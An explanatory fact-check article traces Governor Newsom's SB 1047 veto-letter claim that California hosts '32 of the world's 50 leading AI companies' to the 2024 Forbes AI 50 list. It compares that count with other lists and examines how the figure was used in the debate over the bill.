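# Newsom's claim that California is home to "32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies"

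## The bill, the veto and the sentence with the number

On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. He returned it to the State Senate with a three-page letter explaining his decision. The third paragraph of that letter, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), begins, "California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies".

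Newsom gives the number in the third paragraph of his veto message, after the line returning the bill unsigned and a two-sentence description of what the bill would do. In the rest of that paragraph he attributes the state's lead to its universities, workforce and intellectual freedom, and accepts a "responsibility to regulate this industry". His objections to the bill start on the second page, and he does not mention the figure again.

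### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it 32–1 in May. In August Wiener amended it heavily, partly on advice from the industry. He dropped a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, and removed the penalty of perjury. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), and the Senate agreed to the changes 30–9 the next day. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, six more than the bill had won. The legislature did not override the veto.

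The bill's duties applied to developers of a "covered model". Under the definition in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archive copy of the final bill, a newly trained model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning then took on a developer's duties for the new model.

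At a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, a new model would have reached the bill's two thresholds, the operation count and the $100 million cost, at the same point. Above that price the operation count is harder to reach, and below it the $100 million is. So as computing got cheaper, developers could have used more of it without coming under the law. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operation counts every year, while the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. The bill would have applied to developers doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters.

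The harms in view were very large ones. "Critical harm" meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- a toll on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harm of comparable gravity.

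Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted version and show the Attorney General the full one on request. Before releasing the model or putting it to commercial use, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

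Every year, the developer would also have had to review its protocol and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. From 2026, it would have had to hire an outside auditor annually. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and it barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's rules and guidance. The bill also planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for researchers and startups.

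The bill would not have required companies to get a government agency's permission to train a model. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, made this point to Newsom and the legislature's leaders in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which they signed with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The four called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

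The Attorney General could enforce the bill by suing for damages, punitive damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

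Even after a disaster, a developer was liable only if it had violated the bill, which for the central duties meant failing to take reasonable care. The bill listed four factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, none of them conclusive: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of other developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks. A company whose protocol fell well short of its rivals' would probably have struggled in court.

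### Newsom's objections and concessions

Newsom first objects to using a model's size to decide whether to regulate it. He writes that the debate is about whether regulation should be based on the cost and computation behind a model or on the system's actual risks, and that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He adds that smaller, specialised models, which the bill left out, may turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous".

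The bill had a partial answer to this. From 2027 the agency could have lowered the operation count, and it would have had to take into account how much computing power had gone into models that looked likely to cause critical harm. But the $100 million floor would have stayed. A dangerous model that cost $5 million to train would have remained outside the law however low the agency set the count, and on that point Newsom read the bill correctly. (Whether the omission of small models is a good reason to leave the large ones unregulated too is another matter, and he doesn't argue it.)

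Newsom also objected that SB 1047 took no account of whether a system works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. That is a fair description, since the bill's duties applied to a model however it was used. But this objection supports a narrower law, whereas his worry about small models supports a wider one. Wiener's office made roughly this point in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, saying that in Newsom's account the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two complaints are consistent if Newsom wanted a law that regulated AI by use and ignored size altogether. Such a law would have trouble with the harms SB 1047 was about, however, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon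 can ask a general-purpose chatbot, which nobody would have classed as a high-risk deployment.

Finally, Newsom will not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he seems to mean a study of what AI models can do and how fast that is changing. He cites work in progress, including guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, and his own agencies' analysis of threats to California's infrastructure, but no finding that contradicts the bill. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", arguing that leading AI researchers had helped to craft it, and added that he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to make changes. But his evidence was thin as well. The release mentions a survey in which 73% of AI researchers expressed "substantial" or "extreme"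 concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The survey measures what researchers fear, not what the models can do.

Newsom concedes a lot in his veto message. He agrees with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he calls for safety protocols and for severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He disagrees with people who see no problem to solve, or no role for California in regulating AI's national security implications. He writes that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress does not act, but that it must be based on evidence and science.

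That last concession goes against one of the industry's main arguments. OpenAI had said that regulating AI was a job for the federal government, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had written to Newsom to urge a veto, saying the bill would duplicate federal efforts. Newsom vetoed the bill but did not adopt that argument.

The bill had divided the technology industry. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Elon Musk and Anthropic gave it cautious support, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Other supporters included the Center for AI Safety and more than 125 actors, directors and musicians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon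 Valley* (2024). Several Democratic members of Congress opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* lists Pelosi among the critics who argued that it would "kill California tech".

### The same-day announcements

Newsom announced the veto alongside new AI initiatives. The press release, the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), says he signed 17 bills on generative AI over the previous 30 days, although the list at the end names 18. Most of them deal with a particular use or abuse of AI, such as sexually explicit deepfakes, deceptive election material, digital replicas of performers, and algorithms in health insurers' coverage decisions. Others require developers to disclose information about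 their training data or to mark AI-generated content. Newsom praises this kind of law in the veto message, where he writes of bills on "specific, known risks".

One bill he signed that day, SB 896, is closer in subject to SB 1047. It requires the state's emergency services office to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. It puts no comparable safety duties on the companies that build the models.

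The governor also named three people to help lead work on "workable guardrails" and supply the analysis he had found missing. They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047, as Fortune (2024) noted, and her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

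Newsom released the group's report in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a later bill by Wiener that sets transparency requirements for advanced AI systems and revives CalCompute. The law follows the group's recommendations, according to the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025).

The veto message gives no source for the figure of 32. It probably comes from the Forbes AI 50, a yearly list of promising privately held companies. In December 2025 the Office of the Governor of California (2025) used wording closer to that description, claiming "33 of the top 50 privately held AI companies". A list of privately held companies leaves out publicly traded ones that a reader would also call leading. Newsom also never explains what the number of AI companies based in California has to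 do with whether SB 1047 was a good bill.

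## How the number 32 was produced

The number 32 comes from a list of 50 AI companies that Forbes chose in early 2024. Somebody, presumably on the governor's staff, counted the ones with a head office in California. Anyone with the list can repeat that count, but outsiders can't reproduce the selection because Forbes and its partners worked partly from confidential company data and an unpublished formula.

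### How Forbes chose the companies

Forbes has published its AI 50 list every year since 2019. It produced the 2024 edition, published on 11 April, with the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Meritech Capital. Forbes (2024) described the companies on the list as the "most promising privately-held artificial intelligence companies".

Forbes limited the list to North American companies in its early years and opened it to the rest of the world in 2023, as the law firm Gunderson Dettmer (2023) noted when six of its clients made that year's edition. The words "the world's 50" in Newsom's letter therefore have some basis. According to Best of AI's *AI 50 2024*, a summary of the call for entries, a company had to be privately held and more than 50 per cent independent, which excludes publicly traded companies and subsidiaries of larger firms.

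Entries for the Forbes AI 50 closed on 5 February 2024. Forbes received about 1,900, according to Data Phoenix's *Forbes released its sixth annual AI 50*. It had received nearly 800 the year before. Forbes charges no entry fee.

For the 2026 edition, Forbes used an algorithm followed by judges (Forbes, 2026). It did the same in 2024, though details may have changed in between. Companies describe their business model, their technical staff and how they build and use AI, and they supply figures for valuation, revenue and funds raised. They can submit some of this in confidence or withhold data. Forbes says withholding data does not harm an application, although fuller data can make a company more visible in the review.

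An algorithm developed by Konstantine Buhler, a partner at Sequoia, first sorts the companies by combining their own data with outside signals, such as employee satisfaction scores, funding history and customer traction, to assess qualities including financial strength and organisational culture. In 2026, a panel of judges then evaluated the top 70 companies on technical rigour, technical potential and market competitiveness. Forbes's editors made the final selection. They list the 50 alphabetically, without ranking them.

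Companies did not have to apply in 2026. Forbes, Meritech and Sequoia also looked for strong companies that had not applied, and assessed them using public sources such as the company finance databases PitchBook and Crunchbase. If they did not do this in 2024, a company that never applied could not have made the list.

Sequoia invests in some of the companies it helps to judge, a possible conflict of interest that Forbes discloses. Sequoia had invested in six companies on the 2023 list and Meritech in none, according to Data Phoenix's *AI companies driving innovation* (2023). On the 2024 list, the one relevant to the figure of 32, Sequoia had stakes in 11 of the 50 companies. By 2026, its disclosure named 17.

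Forbes bars judges from evaluating any company in which they have a financial stake. This rule must have applied often in 2026, because 13 of the 16 judges disclosed investments, either their own or their firm's, and five of those 13 disclosed investments in Anthropic. But the rule covers only the judging, and Sequoia's algorithm sorts the companies, including those Sequoia has invested in, before the judges see them.

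None of this shows that Sequoia favoured its companies. An investor that looks for promising AI startups and then writes a formula for finding them will see a lot of overlap even without favouritism. The conflict of interest also can't account for California's majority. Even if all 11 Sequoia companies on the 2024 list were Californian and none deserved its place, removing them would leave California with 21 of the remaining 39, or 54 per cent.

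Funding history is a more likely source of bias. In *Californication of AI* (2025), a reply to a congressional hearing, the California Governor's Office says that more than half of the world's 2024 venture funding for AI and machine learning startups went to companies in the San Francisco Bay Area. A method that credits money raised will tend to favour those companies. That may be justified if investors are good judges of companies. But the office presents the funding share and the count of top companies as separate evidence of California's lead, though they partly measure the same thing.

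### Counting the head offices

The Forbes list gives a head office for each company. Sorted by place, the 2024 edition looks like this:

| Head office | Companies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 21 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Databricks |
| Palo Alto | 4 | Pika |
| Mountain View and Sunnyvale | 4 (2 each) | Cerebras Systems and Figure AI, both in Sunnyvale |
| Menlo Park, Costa Mesa and Sacramento | 3 (1 each) | Anduril (Costa Mesa), Unstructured (Sacramento) |
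| **California** | **32** | |
| Elsewhere in the United States | 7 | Runway and Hugging Face, both in New York |
| Outside the United States | 11 | Mistral (Paris), Cohere (Toronto), Leonardo AI (Sydney) |
| **All companies** | **50** | |

So the number is right for this list. San Francisco alone has more of the companies than everywhere outside California combined. Thirty of the 32 are in the Bay Area. The other two are Anduril, a defence company south of Los Angeles, and Unstructured, which prepares documents for use by AI models. California has 82 per cent of the 39 American companies on the list.

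The count goes by headquarters, so a company with its head office in San Francisco and most of its engineers in London would add only to California's total. The list is also unranked, so OpenAI counts the same as a startup with a few dozen employees.

### The evidence that Newsom used this list

Newsom doesn't name a list in his letter. The California Governor's Office doesn't name one either in *ICYMI* (2025), a press release from the following March whose headline is the figure. The case that the figure came from Forbes therefore has to rest on other sources.

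PCMag, a technology magazine, reported the veto and wrote that Newsom gave the figure "citing a Forbes list". The passage survives in APH Networks' *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill for Only Targeting Large Models*. PCMag's reporter may have found the source through a link in the electronic copy of the letter, or may have recognised the number and added the source. The advocacy groups that sponsored SB 1047 also named Forbes that day. The Hill credited the figure only to Newsom's office.

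Better evidence comes from a year before the veto. On 6 September 2023 Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023), which told state agencies to study generative AI and draw up rules for using it. Its preamble describes California as home to "35 of the world's top 50" AI companies. A month earlier, Axios' *California goes all in on AI*, a story about a report on the geography of the industry, had put the number of Californian companies on the Forbes list at 35.

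How much should two matching numbers count for? Imagine that the governor's staff had used some other list of 50, on which Californian companies were about as common as on Forbes's. By chance alone, such a list would produce exactly 32 about 12 per cent of the time, so a single match is only modest evidence. For it to match in both years, with 35 and then with 32, the chance is between one and two per cent. (This is rough. Two lists of AI companies would share many names, which makes a match likelier, but another list might also have a quite different share of Californians, which makes it less likely.)

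The wording of later statements also suggests that the AI 50 was the source. On 18 September 2025, in the reply to the congressional hearing, the California Governor's Office claimed 33 of the top 50 "privately held" AI companies. The AI 50 only includes privately held companies, and it would be odd to add that restriction to a boast unless the source imposed it.

The 32 therefore almost certainly came from the Forbes AI 50, though neither Newsom nor his staff has said so. His office may also have gotten the figure of 35 secondhand, from Axios or the research Axios was reporting on, and not looked at the list itself until a later edition.

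### Why 35 became 32

The executive order and the veto message, issued a year later, use different editions of the Forbes list, and Forbes selects the 50 companies again for each edition. The count in the veto message is three lower, but that doesn't necessarily mean California lost three leading AI companies, because a company can drop off the list while still operating in California.

For example, Axios mentioned Shield AI, which makes software for flying military aircraft without a pilot, as a San Diego company on the 2023 list. The 2024 list has no company from San Diego, but Shield AI had not left the city. Neeva, a Californian search company also on the 2023 list, became ineligible when the software company Snowflake bought it in May 2023.

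Other companies took their places, and many of these were Californian too. Data Phoenix names LangChain, Baseten and Unstructured among the companies that made the list for the first time in 2024, and all three had head offices in the state. Sequoia Capital's commentary on that edition, *AI 50* (2024), lists Notion of San Francisco and Mistral of Paris as newcomers. It also reports that the number of companies selling general productivity tools to businesses doubled from four to eight, and that there were fewer categories for particular industries. With that much turnover, a change of three in the California count is unremarkable.

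An increase in foreign companies may account for part of the fall. Axios wrote that California had over 80 per cent of the American companies on the 2023 list. Since 35 companies were Californian, at most 43 were American and at least seven were foreign. The 2024 list had 11 foreign companies. But if California's share in 2023 was close to 90 per cent, there were already about 11 foreign companies that year, and the three places California lost went to other American states. California still had over 80 per cent of the American companies in 2024.

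The governor's office was slow to pick up the new edition. On 29 May 2024, seven weeks after Forbes published it, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit* (2024) still gave the number as 35. The same sentence mentioned "high-impact research and education institutions" and credited California with a quarter of all AI patents and conference papers. The office reused the sentence in its press release on the day of the veto, changing 35 to 32 and "AI" to "GenAI". Newsom's letter also gives the figure, then praises the state's "research and education institutions". The opening of that paragraph was therefore probably stock text, which the staff had kept for months and corrected at some point over the summer. They deserve some credit for the correction, since it made the claim less impressive.

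The California Governor's Office was less careful with the number in 2025. Forbes published a new edition of its list that April, and by June the number had risen to 33 in the California Governor's Office's *California leads the nation — again — with most Fortune 500 companies* (2025). The office repeated 33 on 18 September. Eleven days later, when Newsom signed SB 53, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) gave the number as 32 again. Forbes had published no new list in those eleven days, so the two figures can't both be correct counts of the 2025 edition. Most likely, someone copied the 32 from an old press release.

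## What the list measures and what the claim says

Newsom's 32 is the right count for the 2024 Forbes AI 50, but in his letter he presented it as a count of "the world's 50 leading AI companies", which is not what Forbes had listed. On a list closer to his description, California's share would probably have been about half rather than nearly two thirds.

### The words of the claim

Forbes called the 2024 companies "most promising", which is a judgement about their future. Sequoia Capital, one of Forbes's partners, describes the AI 50 as "high-performing privately-held companies applying AI to real-world problems". Some of the 50, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, were clearly leading AI companies in 2024, but many others were startups that were still largely unproven. The list is alphabetical, so its order doesn't separate the two groups.

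If "leading" means something like "biggest", however, counting all 50 companies equally understates California's position. Método Viral's *Forbes AI 50 2026*, a marketing blog's rundown of the latest edition, lists each company's head office and the money it has raised. Californian companies make up 66 per cent of that edition but have raised about 94 per cent of the $306 billion total. OpenAI alone has raised 60 per cent.

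The word "companies" is a bigger problem, because Forbes leaves out publicly traded ones. The list therefore omits Google, Meta, Nvidia and Apple, which are Californian, and Microsoft and Amazon, which are from Washington state. Most readers of the letter would have thought of some of these six long before Pika or Unstructured. Adding all six would give California 36 companies out of 56, which is still 64 per cent. The governor's staff could even have used the missing companies to make a stronger claim. In its September 2025 reply to the congressional hearing, the California Governor's Office points out that Google, Apple and Nvidia are three of the four companies to have passed $3 trillion in value.

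The claim refers to "the world's" leading companies, and Forbes accepts entries from any country, but neither its 2024 list nor its 2026 list includes a Chinese company. Fortune's own list of 50 AI companies, published in November 2024, included eight: Alibaba, Baichuan, Baidu, ByteDance, Kuaishou, MiniMax, ModelBest and Moonshot AI. Alibaba, Baidu and Kuaishou were publicly traded, but the other five were privately held at the time, so Forbes could have considered them. Perhaps they never applied, as a Chinese startup may see little to gain from sending its revenue figures to an American magazine and two American venture capital firms. If these eight companies and the six large American ones were added to the list, California would have 36 out of 64, or 56 per cent.

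Newsom described California as "home to" 32 of the companies, but a headquarters count does not show where a company's staff work or where its computers are. Nscale, the most highly valued AI company in Britain, opened its first physical office in London in September 2025, according to the corporate-location magazine Site Selection, and its latest data centre projects are in Finland and West Virginia.

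AI jobs are much more spread out than AI companies' head offices. California had 82 per cent of the American companies on the 2024 list but, according to Stanford figures quoted by the California Governor's Office, only 15.7 per cent of American AI job postings that year. The comparison is a bit unfair, because banks and hospitals all over the country also advertise AI jobs. But Californian companies also hire outside the state. *The geography of AI* (Muro and Liu, 2021), a Brookings Institution study, listed Facebook and Apple among the top employers of AI workers in Seattle.

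### California's share on other lists

Fortune's list is a better test than adding companies by hand, because its editors considered companies of all sizes worldwide from the start. Kell explained in *AI enters a new phase* (2024) that they picked companies that had "the most traction, such as funding or customers" and whose AI was among the best of its kind.

Fortune gives names without head offices, but 24 of the 50 had theirs in California in late 2024. Three more are arguable. Google DeepMind is a London company with a Californian owner, Abridge has ties to both Pittsburgh and San Francisco, and the chip company Lightmatter has ties to both Boston and Mountain View. California's share is therefore between 48 and 54 per cent. (One of the 24 is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which is not what most people would call a company.)

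Ten companies on Fortune's list are publicly traded, and five of those are Californian: Adobe, AMD, Meta, Nvidia and Salesforce. Including public companies therefore makes little difference to the state's share, as was the case when six large companies were added to the Forbes list. The eight Chinese companies on Fortune's list make more difference. Without them, California would have 57 to 64 per cent of the list, close to its share of Forbes's. The absence of Chinese companies therefore inflates Newsom's figure more than the absence of Google and Microsoft, which a critic would probably raise first.

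California's share also depends on how long the list is. In spring 2026, Site Selection magazine took the 500 most highly valued AI companies in the database of PitchBook, a financial data firm, and sorted them by location. OpenAI comes first, so the ranking must leave out large publicly traded companies such as Nvidia. It also defines AI loosely, since it includes Stripe, which processes payments, and Epic Games, which makes Fortnite. California has eight of the top ten companies and, judging by the exceptions the magazine names, 13 of the top 20, but only 187 of the full 500.

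| List | Companies | Californian | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes AI 50, 2024 | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| The same, plus six large American companies | 56 | 36 | 64% |
| The same, plus eight Chinese companies as well | 64 | 36 | 56% |
| Fortune, 2024 | 50 | 24–27 | 48–54% |
| Fortune, 2024, without Chinese companies | 42 | 24–27 | 57–64% |
| PitchBook by value, 2026: top 10 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| PitchBook by value, 2026: top 20 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
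| PitchBook by value, 2026: top 500 | 500 | 187 | 37% |

California's share falls as the list gets longer, so any figure of this kind depends on the list's length. Newsom's list has 50 companies because Forbes publishes 50 names. California's share would have been higher on a list of ten and much lower on a list of 500.

None of these lists gives reason to doubt that California is ahead. Even in the PitchBook 500, it has more than three times as many companies as China, which has 58. But the other lists cast doubt on the size of its lead, which nobody knows nearly as precisely as "32 of 50" suggests.

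### The wording after the veto

The Office of the Governor of California wrote "GenAI companies" in its press release on the day of the veto, which made the claim less accurate than it was in the letter. Generative AI produces text, images and other content, but the Forbes list also includes a defence company (Anduril), a maker of humanoid robots (Figure AI) and a chip company (Cerebras Systems).

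In March 2025, a release from the California Governor's Office referred to "the nation's top AI companies" in its summary and to the top 50 "worldwide" in the next paragraph. Six days later, a statement in a release from the California Governor's Office (2025) described the state as home to "over half of the world's top AI companies". This vaguer version may be the best one, because it holds even on Fortune's list if at least two of the three arguable companies count as Californian.

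The California Governor's Office changed the number twice in June 2025. It claimed 33 on June 4 but had returned to 32 by June 17, in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025).

| Date | Number | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 (letter) | 32 | "the world's 50 leading AI companies" |
| 29 September 2024 (press release) | 32 | "the world's 50 leading GenAI companies" |
| 12 March 2025 | 32 | "50 top AI companies worldwide" |
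| 4 June 2025 | 33 | "the world's 50 leading AI companies" |
| 17 June 2025 | 32 | "the 50 top AI companies worldwide" |
| 18 September 2025 | 33 | "the top 50 privately held AI companies" |
| 12 December 2025 | 33 | "the 50 top AI companies worldwide" |
| 16 December 2025 | 33 | "the top 50 privately held AI companies" |
| 30 March 2026 | 33 | "the top 50 privately held AI companies" |
| 21 May 2026 | 33 | "the top 50 private AI companies" |

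The accurate description, "privately held", first appears in one of the California Governor's Office's most combative releases, which told Senator Ted Cruz to "be quiet". Perhaps the staff were more careful because they expected hostile readers. *TIME’s Person of the Year was Made in California* (2025) dropped the qualifier in December 2025, but the office restored it four days later. The following spring, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) still included it, and *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026) shortened it to "private". The staff were probably copying from old releases again, since a deliberate decision to mislead would not produce this pattern.

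The unqualified version of the claim spread more widely than the accurate one. The day after Newsom signed SB 53, Fortune (2025) wrote that the law would matter far beyond California because the state had "32 of the world's top 50 AI companies". Fortune's own list from the previous November gives a lower count.

The December 2025 release also shows how the wording misleads. The California Governor's Office asked three chatbots why California is the best place to put an AI company and printed their answers. xAI's chatbot, Grok, answered that 32 of the top 50 AI firms are in California and gave OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia as examples. Three of those four are ineligible for the Forbes list. The office printed this answer below its own figure of 33, apparently without noticing the mismatch or the ineligible examples. A chatbot's answer proves little about California, but a person who took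 the governor's phrase at face value would make the same mistake of including companies that the list excludes.

Newsom has gone further in interviews, claiming "32 of the 50 top market cap AI companies" for the state in a recording indexed by PolitiQuote's *Gavin Newsom*. PolitiQuote has almost the same words from another interview. Its transcripts are automatic and unchecked, but a transcription error is unlikely to produce the same odd phrase twice. Neither recording is dated, but in one the interviewer mentions Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg dining with "this president", which suggests Donald Trump's second term. In a third interview, also undated and indexed by *Gavin Newsom*, he says only "top 50 AI companies".

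The market cap version is wrong. Market capitalisation is the total value of a listed company's shares at their current price, and no company on the Forbes list had listed shares when Forbes chose it. Newsom may have been thinking of valuations, the prices that investors put on private companies when they buy a stake. Forbes collects valuations but doesn't rank companies by them. A listener who hears "market cap" will think of Nvidia and Apple, which the list leaves out.

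No fact-checking organisation appears to have published a check of the figure in any of these versions.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

The claim of 33 is correct for the 2026 edition, which Forbes released on 16 April, according to AIxploria's *Forbes AI 50 2026*. Método Viral lists head offices in San Francisco for 25 of the companies, elsewhere in the Bay Area for seven, and in Los Angeles for one, the video company HeyGen.

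California has 33 companies on the list, one more than in 2024, but its share of the 44 American companies is 75 per cent, down from 82 per cent of the American total in 2024. The number of foreign companies fell from 11 to six, and other American states took four of the five places this freed. New York now has seven companies. The governor quotes only the count, which makes the fall in California's share easy to miss.

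The 2025 edition is harder to check. The governor's office appears to be the only source for a count of 33, and it also used 32 while that edition was current. Its staff gave 33 in March 2026, before Forbes published the new list, and again in May, after the list came out, so either California's count stayed the same or nobody recounted.

### "A quarter of all AI patents"

The governor's staff often pair the company count with a second statistic. In the State of California's *Executive order* of September 2023, Newsom credits San Francisco and San Jose with "a quarter of all AI patents, conference papers, and companies globally". The order gives no source, but two years earlier Muro and Liu wrote that the Bay Area, which they define as the San Francisco and San Jose metropolitan areas, "accounts for about one-quarter of AI conference papers, patents, and companies". The places, the fraction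 and the three things counted are the same. The Axios story that may have given the staff their figure of 35 also cited Brookings research, in the same sentence as the Forbes AI 50.

Muro and Liu compared 384 American metropolitan areas on seven measures, and their percentages are shares of the American total. They counted papers at two leading conferences (NeurIPS and ICML), patents from the US patent office, and companies in the Crunchbase database. The word "globally" is not theirs, and it makes the claim much bigger. In Site Selection's ranking, 68 per cent of the 500 companies are American. If that share held for AI companies in general, a quarter of the American ones would be 17 per cent of the world's.

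The staff made another change on the day of the order. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* (2023) attributes the quarter to the whole state instead of the Bay Area alone, which understates California's share. Los Angeles, San Diego, Santa Cruz and Santa Barbara were among the 13 areas that Muro and Liu placed just behind the Bay Area, so the state must have had more than a quarter of the American total. The two mistakes partly cancel out, but by an unknown amount.

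The statistic also rests on old data, with patents from 2010 to 2019 and papers from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), a Brookings follow-up, used 14 measures instead of seven and found that the Bay Area still dominated but that generative AI was starting to spread the activity to more cities. In March 2026 the California Governor's Office was still using the old number, now stated more precisely, and wrote in the present tense that California "leads with 25% of all AI patents, conference papers, and companies".

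## What the figure did in the argument over the bill

California's lead in AI can support the argument that the state has a special duty to regulate AI companies, or the argument that it has more to lose than other states if it regulates them badly. Newsom used the figure of 32 in his veto message to introduce the first argument. He had made the second, economic argument twelve days earlier at a technology conference.

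### Duty and dominance

Newsom begins the paragraph with the 32 companies and ends it by writing that he takes seriously "the responsibility to regulate this industry". This is a strange way to begin a veto, because the same paragraph would have worked at least as well in a letter announcing that he had signed the bill.

At Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he said of California's lead in AI on 17 September 2024, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He added that signing the "wrong bills" over a few years could have a profound effect on the state's competitiveness. *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills as state leads the charge* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that he worried about a chilling effect "particularly in the open source community",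 meaning developers who publish their models for anyone to download and change. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, he wanted to "maintain our dominance" but also felt "a deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns about AI.

The California Chamber of Commerce included a company count in its economic argument against the bill. In a letter of 6 September on behalf of itself and 13 other business groups, CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom for a veto, arguing that California should not discourage AI growth when it had "35 of the 50 leading AI companies", 21 of them in San Francisco. (The 35 comes from the 2023 edition of the Forbes list, while 21 is San Francisco's total in the 2024 edition, so the chamber may have mixed the two.) Newsom therefore had an economic argument with a company count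 three weeks before he wrote his own letter, but he didn't use it there.

None of the objections in Newsom's letter depends on the number. If California had only five of the 50 companies, a law aimed at expensive models would still miss dangerous small ones, apply the same standards to low-risk uses, and lack the empirical analysis he wanted. He comes closest to an economic objection when he warns of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", but that would harm the public everywhere, whichever state the innovators lived in.

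### Whether the stated reasons were the real ones

Many commentators didn't believe the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the bill, went through it line by line. He didn't dispute the count of 32, but he wrote "Queue the laugh track" in response to the next sentence, in which Newsom explains why California leads.

Mowshowitz mainly disputed Newsom's complaint that the bill left out small models. He said that of course Newsom wouldn't have been more likely to sign a bill with a lower threshold. He suggested instead that Newsom feared for the industry, that the industry had lobbied him successfully, or that he was thinking of a run for president. Mowshowitz also noted that Newsom had worried at Dreamforce about the bill's effect on small developers, but was now objecting that it didn't apply to them.

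The AI publication Transformer agreed. Its article *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* calls the stated logic "nonsensical", arguing that a broader bill would have been even less likely to pass, and blames pressure from investors. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, had hired a Newsom confidant as a lobbyist. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. These ties are evidence that the industry had access to Newsom, but not that it determined his decision. In the same year, he signed a law against "addictive feeds" for children that the industry's trade groups had opposed.

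Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, took more of the letter at face value. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, he called the decision wise because the bill tried to do too much at once. He also believed Newsom's promise to regulate AI further, which worried him because he expected rules on individual uses of AI, with paperwork for every business that tried something new.

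Mowshowitz named Ball as the only person he had found who thought at least some of Newsom's words were genuine. Their disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Newsom could have sincerely wanted more regulation without being willing to sign a broader SB 1047. Both thought Newsom had revealed his position at Dreamforce, and Ball thought the veto had been obvious since the "chilling effect" remark there.

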